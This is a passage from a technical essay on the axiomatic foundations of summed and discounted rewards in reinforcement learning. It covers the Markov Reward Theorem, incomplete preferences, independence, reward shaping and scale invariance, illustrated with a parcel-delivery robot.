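To get one, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to *additivity*. For any opening sequences g and h, lotteries A, B, C and D, and probability p,

p(g·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(g·B) + (1 − p)D

exactly when the same holds with h in place of g. The lotteries C and D serve as a fixed yardstick. If an opening halved the importance of what followed, the difference between A and B would shrink while the difference between C and D stayed the same, and the preference could reverse. Additivity rules this out.

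The proof uses one gamble, an even chance of some history h or nothing, which is as good as an even chance of nothing or h. By additivity, the two sides stay equally good when x is put in front of the first item on each, so an even chance of x·h or nothing is as good as an even chance of x alone or h. In utilities, r(x) + m(x)u(h) = r(x) + u(h), so m(x) = 1 unless h has zero utility. The utility of a history is then the sum of its rewards.

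Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret directly. Additivity implies that, given two openings and two continuations, the better opening followed by the better continuation must be the best of the four combinations. This consequence is easier to check, and memorylessness alone doesn't guarantee it.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues cover plain sums and discounted ones with a single axiom. It relies on comparing the sizes of preferences using only gambles. If the manager is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the manager prefers A to B by exactly as much as C to D. With unequal odds, we can state that one difference is a certain multiple of another.

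*Temporal γ-indifference* requires that placing an event x in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(x) from 0 to 1. Stated as a preference, for all A and B:

[1/(1 + γ(x))] (x·A) + [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(x))] (x·B) + [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))] A.

When γ(x) is 1, all the odds are even. The manager then faces two equally likely histories and doesn't mind which of them x delays, even if one is much better than the other.

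The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r for each event and a discount factor γ for each event, between 0 and 1, such that:

- the empty history has utility 0
- u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h) for every event x and history h
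- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)
- the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its histories.

The rewards are unique up to a change of unit, and the discount factors are the ones for which the axiom holds. Bowling and colleagues give a computer-checked proof in the language Lean.

The earlier utility theorem supplies a utility u, which we can shift so that the empty history has utility 0, and we define r(x) as u(x). If we set A to a history h and B to the empty history in the new axiom, then multiply through by 1 + γ(x), we get u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h). Conversely, if such rewards exist, then u(x·A) − γ(x)u(A) equals r(x) for every A. It is therefore the same for A and B, and rearranging that equality gives the axiom.

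Additivity is the case in which every factor is 1. Memorylessness allows any positive factor, including one above 1. It doesn't allow a factor of 0, although Bowling and colleagues state that it does. If an event x had factor 0, nothing after it would matter, so the manager would be indifferent between x·A and x·B even if she preferred A to B. Their own axiom does allow 0, which lets it accommodate tasks that end and start afresh.

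The theorem also covers average reward, where the aim is a high reward per step over an endless run. In this case every discount factor is 1. A robot that averages 0.9 per step will eventually overtake one that averages 0.8 in total reward and stay ahead, however badly it starts. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if its total is higher from some run length onward, so the higher average wins. The preferences determine the discount factors, so the choice between discounted, episodic and average reward is not a matter of convenience for the designer.

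### Discounts that depend on the situation

Most work in reinforcement learning uses one discount factor throughout. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this excludes some reasonable preferences. Imagine someone who will walk along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. The walker can drop down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis assigns these utilities:

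| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| From the middle, drop to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step first, then drop | 70 |
| From the high path, drop twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step first, then drop twice | 60 |

Suppose a single factor γ below 1 applied everywhere. Walking one step on the middle path before dropping is worth 70, so the reward for that step is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle step earns 10 − 10γ more, so staying on the middle path forever would be better than staying on the high one. But staying on the middle path has utility 0 and staying on the high path has utility 50, so no such factor fits.

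Using a separate discount factor for each path does reproduce these values. If a step on the high path earns 25 with a factor of 0.5, and a step on the middle path earns 0 with a factor of 0.875, then staying on the high path forever is worth 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and taking one step on it before dropping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. The values for the middle path also match.

Pitis shows that these preferences satisfy seven axioms of rational planning, four of which are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The most important of the other three is *dynamic consistency*, which requires that taking an action not change how the walker ranks the plans that could follow it. This axiom has the same role as memorylessness and leads to the same formula, with a reward and a factor for each situation and action.

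Pitis ranks pairs of a starting situation and a policy, because a finished history doesn't show what the agent would have done in a dangerous place it happened to avoid. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead rank finite histories, which they consider simpler. Histories are easier to ask a manager about, and Pitis concedes that people can't readily express preferences between whole policies from arbitrary starting points.

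Pitis also allows factors above 1, provided that the distant future eventually stops mattering. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein, two economists who had derived similar formulas, capped the factor at 1 because they assumed that every conceivable history has a utility within fixed limits. Repeatedly adding an event with a factor above 1 to the front of a history would break those limits. Pitis replies that a chess program needn't evaluate the same pawn move played again and again, because no game contains it. Utility can also stay finite when the factor is above 1. Suppose the walker trips half the time on the high path and slides to the middle, where dropping at once is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, the utility of trying to stay high is U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5.

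A fixed factor may still be good enough if the agent finds the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that make the right policy optimal and give it the right value. Those rewards can still rank the other policies wrongly, as on the cliff, so an agent that doesn't find the best policy may settle on the worse of two imperfect ones.

### Working out the manager's rewards

If the manager's preferences satisfy the five axioms, we can work out her rewards by asking her a few questions. The empty history is worth 0, and we can choose the unit so that an on-time parcel is worth 1. We then ask her what chance of an on-time parcel, with no delivery otherwise, is as good as a parcel that will certainly be late. She answers 0.6, so the reward for a late parcel is 0.6.

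Bowling and colleagues find an event's discount factor, γ, by comparing one occurrence with two in a row. If one on-time parcel has reward r, two are worth r + γr, so γ is the utility of two divided by r, minus 1. Suppose r is 1 and the manager finds one on-time parcel for certain as good as an even chance of two or nothing. Then two are worth 2 and γ is 1. If the manager needed a 5/9 chance of two instead, two would be worth 1.8 and γ would be 0.8. A missed delivery may be worth exactly 0, and then the formula doesn't work because it divides by the reward. In that case, we can put an on-time parcel after the miss and compare the pair with an on-time parcel alone.

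With three events, five answers are enough to determine the utility of a history of any length, but only if the axioms hold. Two answers give the rewards of late and missed parcels, and three give the discount factors. A further question helps to check whether the axioms hold.

Suppose the manager's discount factors are all 1. "On time, late" is then worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and an even gamble between it and the empty history is worth 0.8. An even gamble between an on-time parcel alone and a late parcel alone is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.8, so she should be indifferent. Both gambles give her an even chance of each delivery and differ only in whether the two deliveries come together. If she prefers one gamble, an undiscounted sum can't represent her preferences.

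Her preferences might still fit a discounted sum. With a factor of 0.8 after an on-time parcel, "on time, late" is worth 1.48 and the first gamble only 0.74, so she should prefer the second. Under the axiom, the probabilities in both gambles are then 5/9 and 4/9 instead of 1/2 each. A 5/9 chance of "on time, late" and a 4/9 chance of nothing is worth 0.82, the same as a 5/9 chance of an on-time parcel alone and a 4/9 chance of a late one alone.

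### Three managers who agree until there is a risk

Suppose an on-time parcel is worth 1 and a missed one 0, with no discounting. One gamble gives an even chance of two on-time parcels or two misses. Another gives an even chance of "on time, missed" or "missed, on time". Both have an expected total of 1, so a manager who maximizes the expected sum is indifferent between them.

But the second gamble guarantees exactly one on-time parcel, and another manager may prefer it for that reason. She may still rank sure histories by how many parcels arrive on time, in which case a sum represents that ranking perfectly. Her utility might be the square root of the total. A third manager's utility might be 1 − 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of on-time parcels:

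| On-time parcels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Square root | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

All three managers rank sure histories in the same order. But the square root assigns the gamble between two on-time parcels and two misses a value of 0.71, compared with 1 for a guaranteed single parcel, and the last row assigns them 0.375 and 0.5.

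The square-root utility can't be written using a reward and discount factor for each event, because it violates memorylessness. Suppose this manager can have one on-time parcel out of three for certain, or an even chance of all three or none. She takes the certain parcel, which has a utility of 1, over the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.87. Now suppose one more on-time parcel comes before both options. The certain option then totals 2 parcels, with a utility of 1.41, while the gamble totals 4 or 1, with an expected utility of 1.5, so she takes the gamble.

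The third manager also avoids risk, but her preferences satisfy the Markov Reward Theorem. An on-time parcel has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a miss has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. Two on-time parcels are then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, as in the table. Her discount factor makes each further on-time parcel add less than the last, and it has nothing to do with impatience.

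Decision theorists often use "value" for numbers that rank sure outcomes and "utility" for numbers whose expected value ranks gambles. The two need not be the same. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) therefore gives one group of axioms for sure sequences and another for continuations that depend on chance. A designer who asks the manager only about sure histories can't tell which row of the table describes her, and a robot that adds up rewards will take risks as if the first row did.

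### Having no preference

Completeness allows the manager three answers: the first option is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Some people think there is a fourth, that the two can't be compared. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values can be incomparable. She observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may likewise have no common measure. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that anyone who expresses a goal as a reward has to reject such incomparability.

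Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the *small improvement test*, which distinguishes having no preference from being indifferent. Suppose the manager prefers neither a fast routine that jostles pedestrians nor a slow one that gives them room. The fast routine then becomes a minute faster, which she counts as an improvement. If the original routines were equally good, transitivity would make the improved one better than the slow one. If she still prefers neither, the original routines were not equally good, and no single utility can represent her answers.

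A few philosophers reply that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. Wang gives the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This doesn't refute the reply, since the student might still not know how much weight to give each consideration. But if a designer can't find out the weights either, believing that they exist doesn't help.

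*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses biology to argue against completeness. Evolution produces organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. That may be true, but completeness is about one manager's preferences, which could be complete even if there is no natural ranking of organisms.

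Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. According to Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. If we drop that axiom and keep the others, several utilities can replace the single one. The manager then prefers one lottery to another only if its expected value is at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. In the example, one utility could measure speed and another pedestrians' comfort. Saving an extra minute doesn't make up for the discomfort, so the improved routine is still incomparable with the slow one.

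A robot with several utilities usually has no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy beats on every utility. Several utilities are also harder to learn. Drago and colleagues let people answer "incomparable" when they compare two histories. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no suitable model of these answers has a convex loss function, so a program that fits the model may get stuck on a poor fit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems usually comes from people who had to choose one option, which hides any incomparability.

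A single reward can be consistent with the manager's incomplete preferences. Any weighted sum of her utilities, with positive weights, matches her ranking wherever she has a preference. It also ranks the options she left unranked, in an order that depends on the weights. The robot has to take some road, so somebody must settle these cases, but a reader can't tell from the resulting numbers which comparisons were hers.

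### Does independence ask too much?

The best-known evidence against independence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the usual version, people first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, and many take the second. In each pair, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, and independence implies that this one difference should not affect which option people prefer.

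Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. This is a good reply if the choices are mistakes, but it is less convincing when someone understands the axiom and still stands by both choices.

Another reply is that the outcomes need a fuller description. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing after a long shot. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) deals with utilities that depend on what would have happened under other decisions. Preferences based on such utilities can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if outcomes include only what happened, but they satisfy the axioms once each outcome also includes what would have happened otherwise. As with "late after late", this changes what we are measuring. If any difference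 between situations can count as a different outcome, no choice can violate independence.

Some goals violate independence by design. Suppose the manager wants the fastest service with at most a 10% chance of a missed delivery. The main road has an expected reward of 0.8 per parcel and the back streets 0.6, but the main road's 20% chance of a missed delivery exceeds her limit, so she prefers the back streets.

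Now suppose roadworks close the main road on half of all days, forcing the robot to use the back streets. If it takes the main road on the other days, its overall chance of a miss is exactly 10%, which is allowed, and its expected reward is 0.7, which beats 0.6. The manager now prefers the main road on days when it is open, even though both plans include the same half-chance of roadworks. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximizing one reward under a limit on another breaks independence.

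They add a weaker condition for anyone who would rather give up the axiom. *Sequential consistency* requires that if one continuation of a possible history is better than another, it remains better once that history has happened. Independence implies this condition, and they find it much harder to reject. The manager violates it because on a morning when the main road is open, the chance of a miss on that road is 20%, so her rule forbids what she planned. She could stick to the plan by counting the closed days too, but her choice would then depend on roadworks that didn't happen.

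In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) keeps independence only for chance in the environment. Many reinforcement learning programs choose an action of value Q with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β favours the best actions more strongly. They also add a bonus to the value of a situation for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the program spreads its choices. Suppose the robot can choose among three roads, each worth 1, and β is 1. With the bonus, the situation is worth 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1. A lottery that picked one of the roads for the robot would be worth only 1. If independence applied to the robot's own choices, these two values would have to be equal.

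Pitis argues that they needn't be, because an agent that chooses for itself can still change course, while an agent that faces a lottery can't. Independence therefore applies to chance events such as traffic and weather, and other axioms apply to the agent's choices. One requires the relative probability of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values. Another requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were no longer available. Two further conditions are that better actions are more likely and that improving an option never lowers the value of the choice. If there are at least three actions, these requirements together lead to exactly this rule and this bonus.

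The argument shows that the bonus is consistent with expected utility for environmental risks, but Pitis assumes that choice is valuable in itself, and the axiom about lost value is a strong one. The bonus also depends on how we count actions. If we list the two sides of one road as separate options, the robot has four actions instead of three, and the value of its situation rises from 2.1 to 2.4 even though it can't go anywhere new. Pitis gives a similar warning about a language model with eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%.

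## Which statements about summed rewards survive a change of scale

If the manager's preferences pass the tests for a sum, people who read her rewards might conclude that an on-time parcel is worth three times a late one, or that Monday's round went twice as well as Tuesday's. Such statements are meaningful only if they hold for every set of rewards that represents her preferences equally well. Conjoint measurement, Koopmans's discounted sum and the Markov Reward Theorem each allow different alternative sets of rewards.

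### How far the numbers can change

Conjoint measurement ranks sure histories with a fixed number of steps. When we built a standard sequence from the manager's answers, we chose which delay had a value of zero at each step and which improvement counted as one unit, and her answers determined the rest. Another analyst could choose a new zero for each step, but only one new unit for all of them, because we measured each parcel's delays against the other's. The analyst can therefore replace step values v₁ and v₂ with av₁ + b₁ and av₂ + b₂, where a is positive and the same at both steps.

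Suppose we multiply the rewards at both steps by the same positive number a, then add b₁ to those at the first step and b₂ to those at the second. A total T becomes aT + b₁ + b₂, so the order of the totals stays the same, and so does the ratio between any two gaps. We can therefore meaningfully say that one improvement is worth twice another, even if they happen at different steps. But we can't meaningfully say that an on-time parcel has a higher value at the first step than at the second, because the choice of b₁ and b₂ can reverse that comparison.

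With only a few events, the ranking constrains the numbers even less. The repaired ranking of nine histories had values of 0, 10 and 15 for missed, late and on-time parcels at the first step and 0, 12 and 18 at the second. Values of 0, 10 and 13 at the first step and 0, 11 and 20 at the second give the same ranking. We can infer from the ranking that improving the second parcel from late to on time is worth more than improving the first, but not how much more. It is worth 1.2 times as much under the original values and 3 times as much under the new ones.

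In Koopmans's form, one reward u serves every step, so we can't shift the zero point of one step's reward without shifting the others. We can replace u with au + b, which adds b/(1 − γ) to the total of every endless history, but we can't change the discount factor γ. For example, we can replace rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for on-time, late and missed parcels with 13, 11 and 10. An on-time parcel is then no longer worth three times as much as a late one, but improving a parcel from missed to on time is still worth three times as much as improving it from missed to late.

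The Markov Reward Theorem covers histories of different lengths, including the empty one, which has a return of zero because there are no rewards to add. If we added b to every reward, a longer history would usually gain a different amount from a shorter one, and the empty history would gain nothing. We can therefore change the unit of reward but not its zero point. Giving an event a reward of zero means that the manager finds a round consisting of that event alone exactly as good as no round at all.

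| Is the statement meaningful? | Conjoint measurement | Koopmans | Markov Reward Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One history has a larger total than another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One gap between totals is twice another gap | Yes, if events are finely graded | Yes | Yes |
| Improving a parcel from missed to on time adds more at step 1 than at step 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An on-time parcel adds more at step 1 than at step 2 | No | No | Yes |
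| An on-time parcel is worth three times a late one | No | No | Yes |
| A late parcel has a positive reward | No | No | Yes |

"Larger by 10 points" is not meaningful in any of the three, because the unit is always free.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the robot can finish a round in two steps with a reward of −1 each, or in four steps with −0.6 each. The totals are −2 and −2.4, so two steps are better. If the designer adds 1 to every reward to avoid negative numbers, the totals become 0 and 1.6, and four steps are better. Likewise, if we add 1 to each reward for the robot that loses 1 for every second in a maze, it no longer has any reason to leave, and if we add 2, it does best by staying inside.

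Adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change how histories rank if they all have the same number of steps, because they all gain the same amount. The ranking also stays the same if every history is endless and has the same discount factor γ below 1, since each gains b/(1 − γ). If histories end at different times, the shift can change the ranking even with discounting. With γ = 0.9 and b = 1, a two-step history gains 1.9 and a four-step history gains about 3.44, so the longer one can still overtake the shorter.

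If discount factors vary between events, adding a constant to every reward can change how histories are ranked, even when they all have the same length. One manager in the previous section had a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ for n on-time parcels. An on-time parcel had a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a miss had a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. She values two on-time parcels at 0.75 and a miss followed by an on-time parcel at 0.5. If we add 1 to both rewards, the first history is worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the second is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so a robot that maximizes the new rewards would choose to miss the first delivery.

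### Potential-based shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that adding a constant to every reward in an endless discounted task is a special case of *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

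Suppose the robot's battery is either full or low after each parcel, and the designer wants to encourage charging. If the robot gets a bonus of 9 whenever the battery goes from low to full, it could run the battery down to collect the bonus again. The designer can instead give a full battery a potential of 10 and a low one a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Charging still earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, but running the battery down now loses 10. Charging it and then running it down adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 to the discounted total. Charging it and keeping it full forever also adds 0, because each later step subtracts 1, and the discounted sum of those subtractions is 9.

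In general, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) over a history that starts in state s₀ and reaches s_T after T steps. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer. The second depends only on where the robot started, so shaping can't change which policy is best from there. Gleave and colleagues cite Ng's work for the converse, that any other addition to the reward changes the best policies for some reward and some environment.

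A shift of 1 with γ = 0.9 is the same as a potential of −10 in every state, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Setting the potential to 0 once a round is over makes the shift safe when rounds end. Every step then gains 1 except the last, which gains 10. A round of two steps gains 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and a round of four gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 10.

Shaping preserves the ranking of policies but can change the size and even the sign of a single reward. Anyone who cares only about ranking policies can therefore change the rewards in far more ways than the Markov Reward Theorem allows. Skalse and Abate (2024) identified these ways in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a known environment and a fixed discount factor. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if we can turn one into the other with a change of unit, potential-based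 shaping and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Redistributing reward between outcomes can make the rewards look absurd without changing how they rank policies. On the main road, a parcel is on time with probability 0.8 and missed with probability 0.2, so rewards of 3 for an on-time parcel and 0 for a miss have an expected value of 2.4. Rewards of 2 and 4 on that road have the same expected value, so both sets rank every policy in this town identically, although the second rewards a miss more than a success. If traffic gets worse and the robot misses 90% of deliveries on the main road, that road's expected reward is 0.3 under the first set and 3.8 under the second. The back streets still earn 1, so a robot with the second set keeps taking the main road.

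Gleave and colleagues avoid this problem by treating two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by shaping and a change of unit. These differences leave the best policies the same in every environment. They also warn against checking only what a robot does in the environment where it learned. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

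### Criteria with separate units

So far, we have applied the same change of unit to every reward. But a designer who combines several criteria may measure each in a different unit. Suppose the fast routine moves at 6 km/h and leaves pedestrians 1 metre of room, and the slow one moves at 4 km/h and leaves them 2 metres. If we add the two numbers for each routine, the fast one scores 7 and the slow one 6. If we measure the room in centimetres instead, the fast one scores 106 and the slow one 204.

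Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them puts the slow routine ahead in both units, by 8 to 6 in metres and by 800 to 600 in centimetres. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, gives the same ranking.

R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that an admissible change to the inputs of a formula should produce an admissible change to its output. János Aczél, Fred Roberts and others later worked out which formulas meet this condition. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) and *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) set out the results. For positive quantities on ratio scales with separate units, the only continuous formulas that meet the condition are products of powers, such as a constant times xᶜyᵈ.

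The reason is short. Let F combine two positive numbers, and suppose that multiplying them by r and s multiplies the result by a factor that depends only on r and s. We can choose the unit of the result so that F(1, 1) = 1. The factor must then be F(r, s), which gives

F(rx, sy) = F(r, s)F(x, y).

It follows that F(x, y) = F(x, 1)F(1, y). The value of each factor at a product of two numbers is the product of its values at those numbers, and the only continuous functions with this property are powers.

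The manager may still have reasons not to multiply her criteria. A product with equal exponents implies that doubling the room always makes up for halving the speed, which she may not believe. Other exponents imply other trade-offs, so somebody has to choose the exponents. Multiplying also gives a score of zero to any routine that leaves no room, however fast it is.

A sum works just as well if it includes an exchange rate. If a metre of room is worth 1 km/h, then a centimetre is worth 0.01 km/h, and the fast routine wins 7 to 6 in either unit. The *common unit* condition requires one unit of reward to be worth the same on every criterion. Conjoint measurement meets this condition by measuring each component against the others.

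If each criterion has its own zero and unit, no formula allows a trade-off between them. The fast routine is better on speed and worse on room, and by changing the zeros and units separately, we can turn the two routines' scores into those of any other pair in which one is faster and the other leaves more room. A formula that ranks the faster routine higher in one such pair must therefore do so in all of them. Even the smallest advantage in speed would then outweigh any amount of room, so a continuous formula cannot depend on room at all.

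Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon reach a similar conclusion in *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data* (2026). They find that a suitable function can depend on only one component, which they compare to the dictator in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. But they state their theorem for a single change of unit and zero shared by all components, and in that form it is false. Multiplying each of n components by a positive number a and then adding b turns their sum S into aS + nb, which preserves the order of sums. The theorem covers only functions that are never negative, but 2 to the power of the sum meets that condition and depends on every component. Their proof multiplies different components by different factors, so it is relevant only when the components have separate scales.

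### Labels that carry only an order

If rewards represent only a ranking of events, they don't determine which total is larger, as the robot's first example showed. With labels of 1, 3 and 4 for missed, late and on-time parcels, "missed, on time" totals 5 and "late, late" totals 6. Changing the 4 to 10 preserves the ranking but raises the first total to 11, making it the larger one.

The same thing happens to averages. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* (Fisher, 2004) retells an example from Fred Roberts in which one group of three people gets ratings of 4, 4 and 4 and another gets 5, 4 and 1, so the means are 4 and 3.33. Roberts then relabels the ratings from 1 to 5 as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which keeps their order, and the means become 100 and 101. Both groups have a median of 4 before the change and 100 after it.

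Medians survive because the median is the middle rating, and relabelling doesn't change which rating is in the middle. Marichal and Mesiar describe all the continuous rules with this property when the inputs share one ordinal scale that covers all real numbers. These rules use only minimums and maximums. For example, the median of three numbers is the largest of their pairwise minimums. A rule that also treats all inputs alike must pick the value at a fixed position in the order, such as the lowest or second lowest.

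With an even number of inputs, the median is usually the average of the middle two, which requires arithmetic on the labels. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention picking the lower of the two instead. For "missed, on time" and "late, late", the lower medians are "missed" and "late", so "late, late" wins. If we pick the upper one, "missed, on time" wins. Both results hold for any labels that keep the outcomes in the same order.

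Dietrich and List favour the median for combining people's judgements, partly because a few extreme estimates hardly affect it. For a delivery robot, this robustness is a serious drawback. Three on-time deliveries have the same median as one missed and two on time, so a robot that maximized the median would have no reason to avoid missing one delivery in every three. The median doesn't depend on how far apart the events are in value because it ignores most of them.

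### Is the sum a convention?

We could give each rod the number 2 to the power of its length in feet. Rods of 2 and 3 feet would get 4 and 8, and the rod made by laying them end to end would get 32, their product. Longer rods would still get larger numbers. Physicists add lengths because it is convenient, though nothing about rods requires it.

The same holds for sure histories, which a product of step values can rank as well as a sum can. If an improvement worth one unit in the sum becomes a factor of 2 in the product, an improvement worth two units becomes a factor of 4. Both versions represent the fact that the manager finds the larger improvement as good as two smaller ones in a row, but we can call it "twice as large" only if we have agreed to add.

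This freedom disappears when choices involve gambles, as in the example of the three managers who disagreed only about risk. A manager who maximized the average product would differ from all three. She would prefer an even chance of two on-time parcels or none to one for certain, because the gamble's average product is (2² + 2⁰)/2 = 2.5, while one certain parcel gives 2.

The utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ also involves multiplication, since each on-time parcel halves the distance between that manager's utility and 1. The Markov Reward Theorem can represent her preferences because its formula includes multiplication by discount factors. Somebody can therefore have preferences that fit the theorem without valuing parcels by adding them up in the ordinary sense.

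### Are Stevens's rules too strict?

Many methodologists conclude that nobody should average ordinal data, because relabelling can reverse a comparison of averages. Fisher takes this view of Roberts's example, since the result depends on the labels and not on the groups. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine average such data anyway, and Larroulet Philippi (2022) argues in *On Measurement Scales* that they are often right to do so.

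Even Stevens's rules permit some comparisons of averages. One group has the higher average under every increasing relabelling if and only if it *stochastically dominates* the other. This means that its share at or below each grade is never larger than the other group's, and is smaller for at least one grade. A road with 10% missed, 20% late and 70% on-time parcels dominates one with 20%, 20% and 60%, so its average is higher however we space the labels.

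Larroulet Philippi mainly argues that researchers usually know more than the order of the grades. They may know that no gap between neighbouring grades is three or more times as large as another. Suppose the manager knows this about her three events and wants to compare one missed and three on-time parcels with four late ones. Neither set dominates the other. The first has the higher total if the gap between missed and late is less than three times the gap between late and on time, and she knows that it is. She can safely draw this conclusion, although a strict reading of the rules would forbid it.

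In his probabilistic model, averages provide no evidence only if researchers are certain that the gaps are wildly uneven, which they seldom have reason to be. Complete ignorance about the gaps could also justify the ban if we represent it with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, but he thinks such ignorance is just as rare. Even the Mohs scale of hardness, the standard example of an ordinal scale, turned out to have fairly equal gaps except for the last.

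The word "meaningless" is controversial. Roberts and colleagues cite Joel Michell's objection that the word encourages people to disregard statements that sometimes deserve attention. Larroulet Philippi agrees with Michell that the issue is which inferences are valid, not which sentences have meaning.

His argument is convincing for a researcher who compares two given groups and knows something about the gaps. It is less helpful to a designer who typed in 4, 3 and 1 without asking anyone, because that spacing isn't based on any knowledge. A robot also searches through many policies for the one with the highest total, rather than comparing just two groups, and a small error in the spacing can determine which policy it finds. The manager can often settle the matter by answering one question about a gamble, which is better than banning the sum or hoping that the gaps are even.

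### Averages and group scores in training

Programs that train AI systems often average rewards or rescale them, which changes what the numbers can represent. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, describe a system for training computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. A model scores each attempt as a whole and assigns every step to one of nine classes. The classes have fixed scores, from 0.15 for completing part of the task to −0.15 for a wrong action that affects the result. The reward for an attempt with N steps is

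R = score for the whole attempt + (2/N) × sum of the step scores.

Wan and colleagues divide by N so that a longer attempt doesn't score higher just for its length. Averaging also makes a constant shift harmless, since adding 0.1 to every step score adds 0.2 to every attempt, whatever its length. Roberts and colleagues give the general rule that comparing means is meaningful on an interval scale, even when the groups differ in size.

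But with averaging, the same score no longer changes the reward by the same amount in every attempt. Completing part of a task adds 0.06 to the reward for a five-step attempt and only 0.02 for a fifteen-step one. A wrong action also lowers the reward less in a longer attempt, so extra steps that score zero can reduce the effect of a mistake. The scoring limits this by subtracting 0.05 for a pointless repetition. In the earlier example with rewards of −1 and −0.6, averaging ranks four steps above two with or without the shift, but this ranking no longer represents a wish to keep the total penalty low.

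The system then compares eight attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Replacing every reward R in the group with aR + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the results. The results keep both the order of the attempts and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 put the middle attempt close to the worst, while rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 put it close to the best. Wan and colleagues write that the agent receives the relative order of the attempts and not their absolute scores, but this description leaves out the gaps.

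Rescaling the final reward doesn't change the relative weight of its two parts, the whole-attempt score and the step scores. Wan and colleagues note that changing the unit of the whole-attempt score alone does change it. They chose the weight of 2 before training and tried no other value. In the setting where they tested the effect of the step scores separately, including them raised success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. This supports the formula as a training method, but it doesn't establish that 2 is the right weight.

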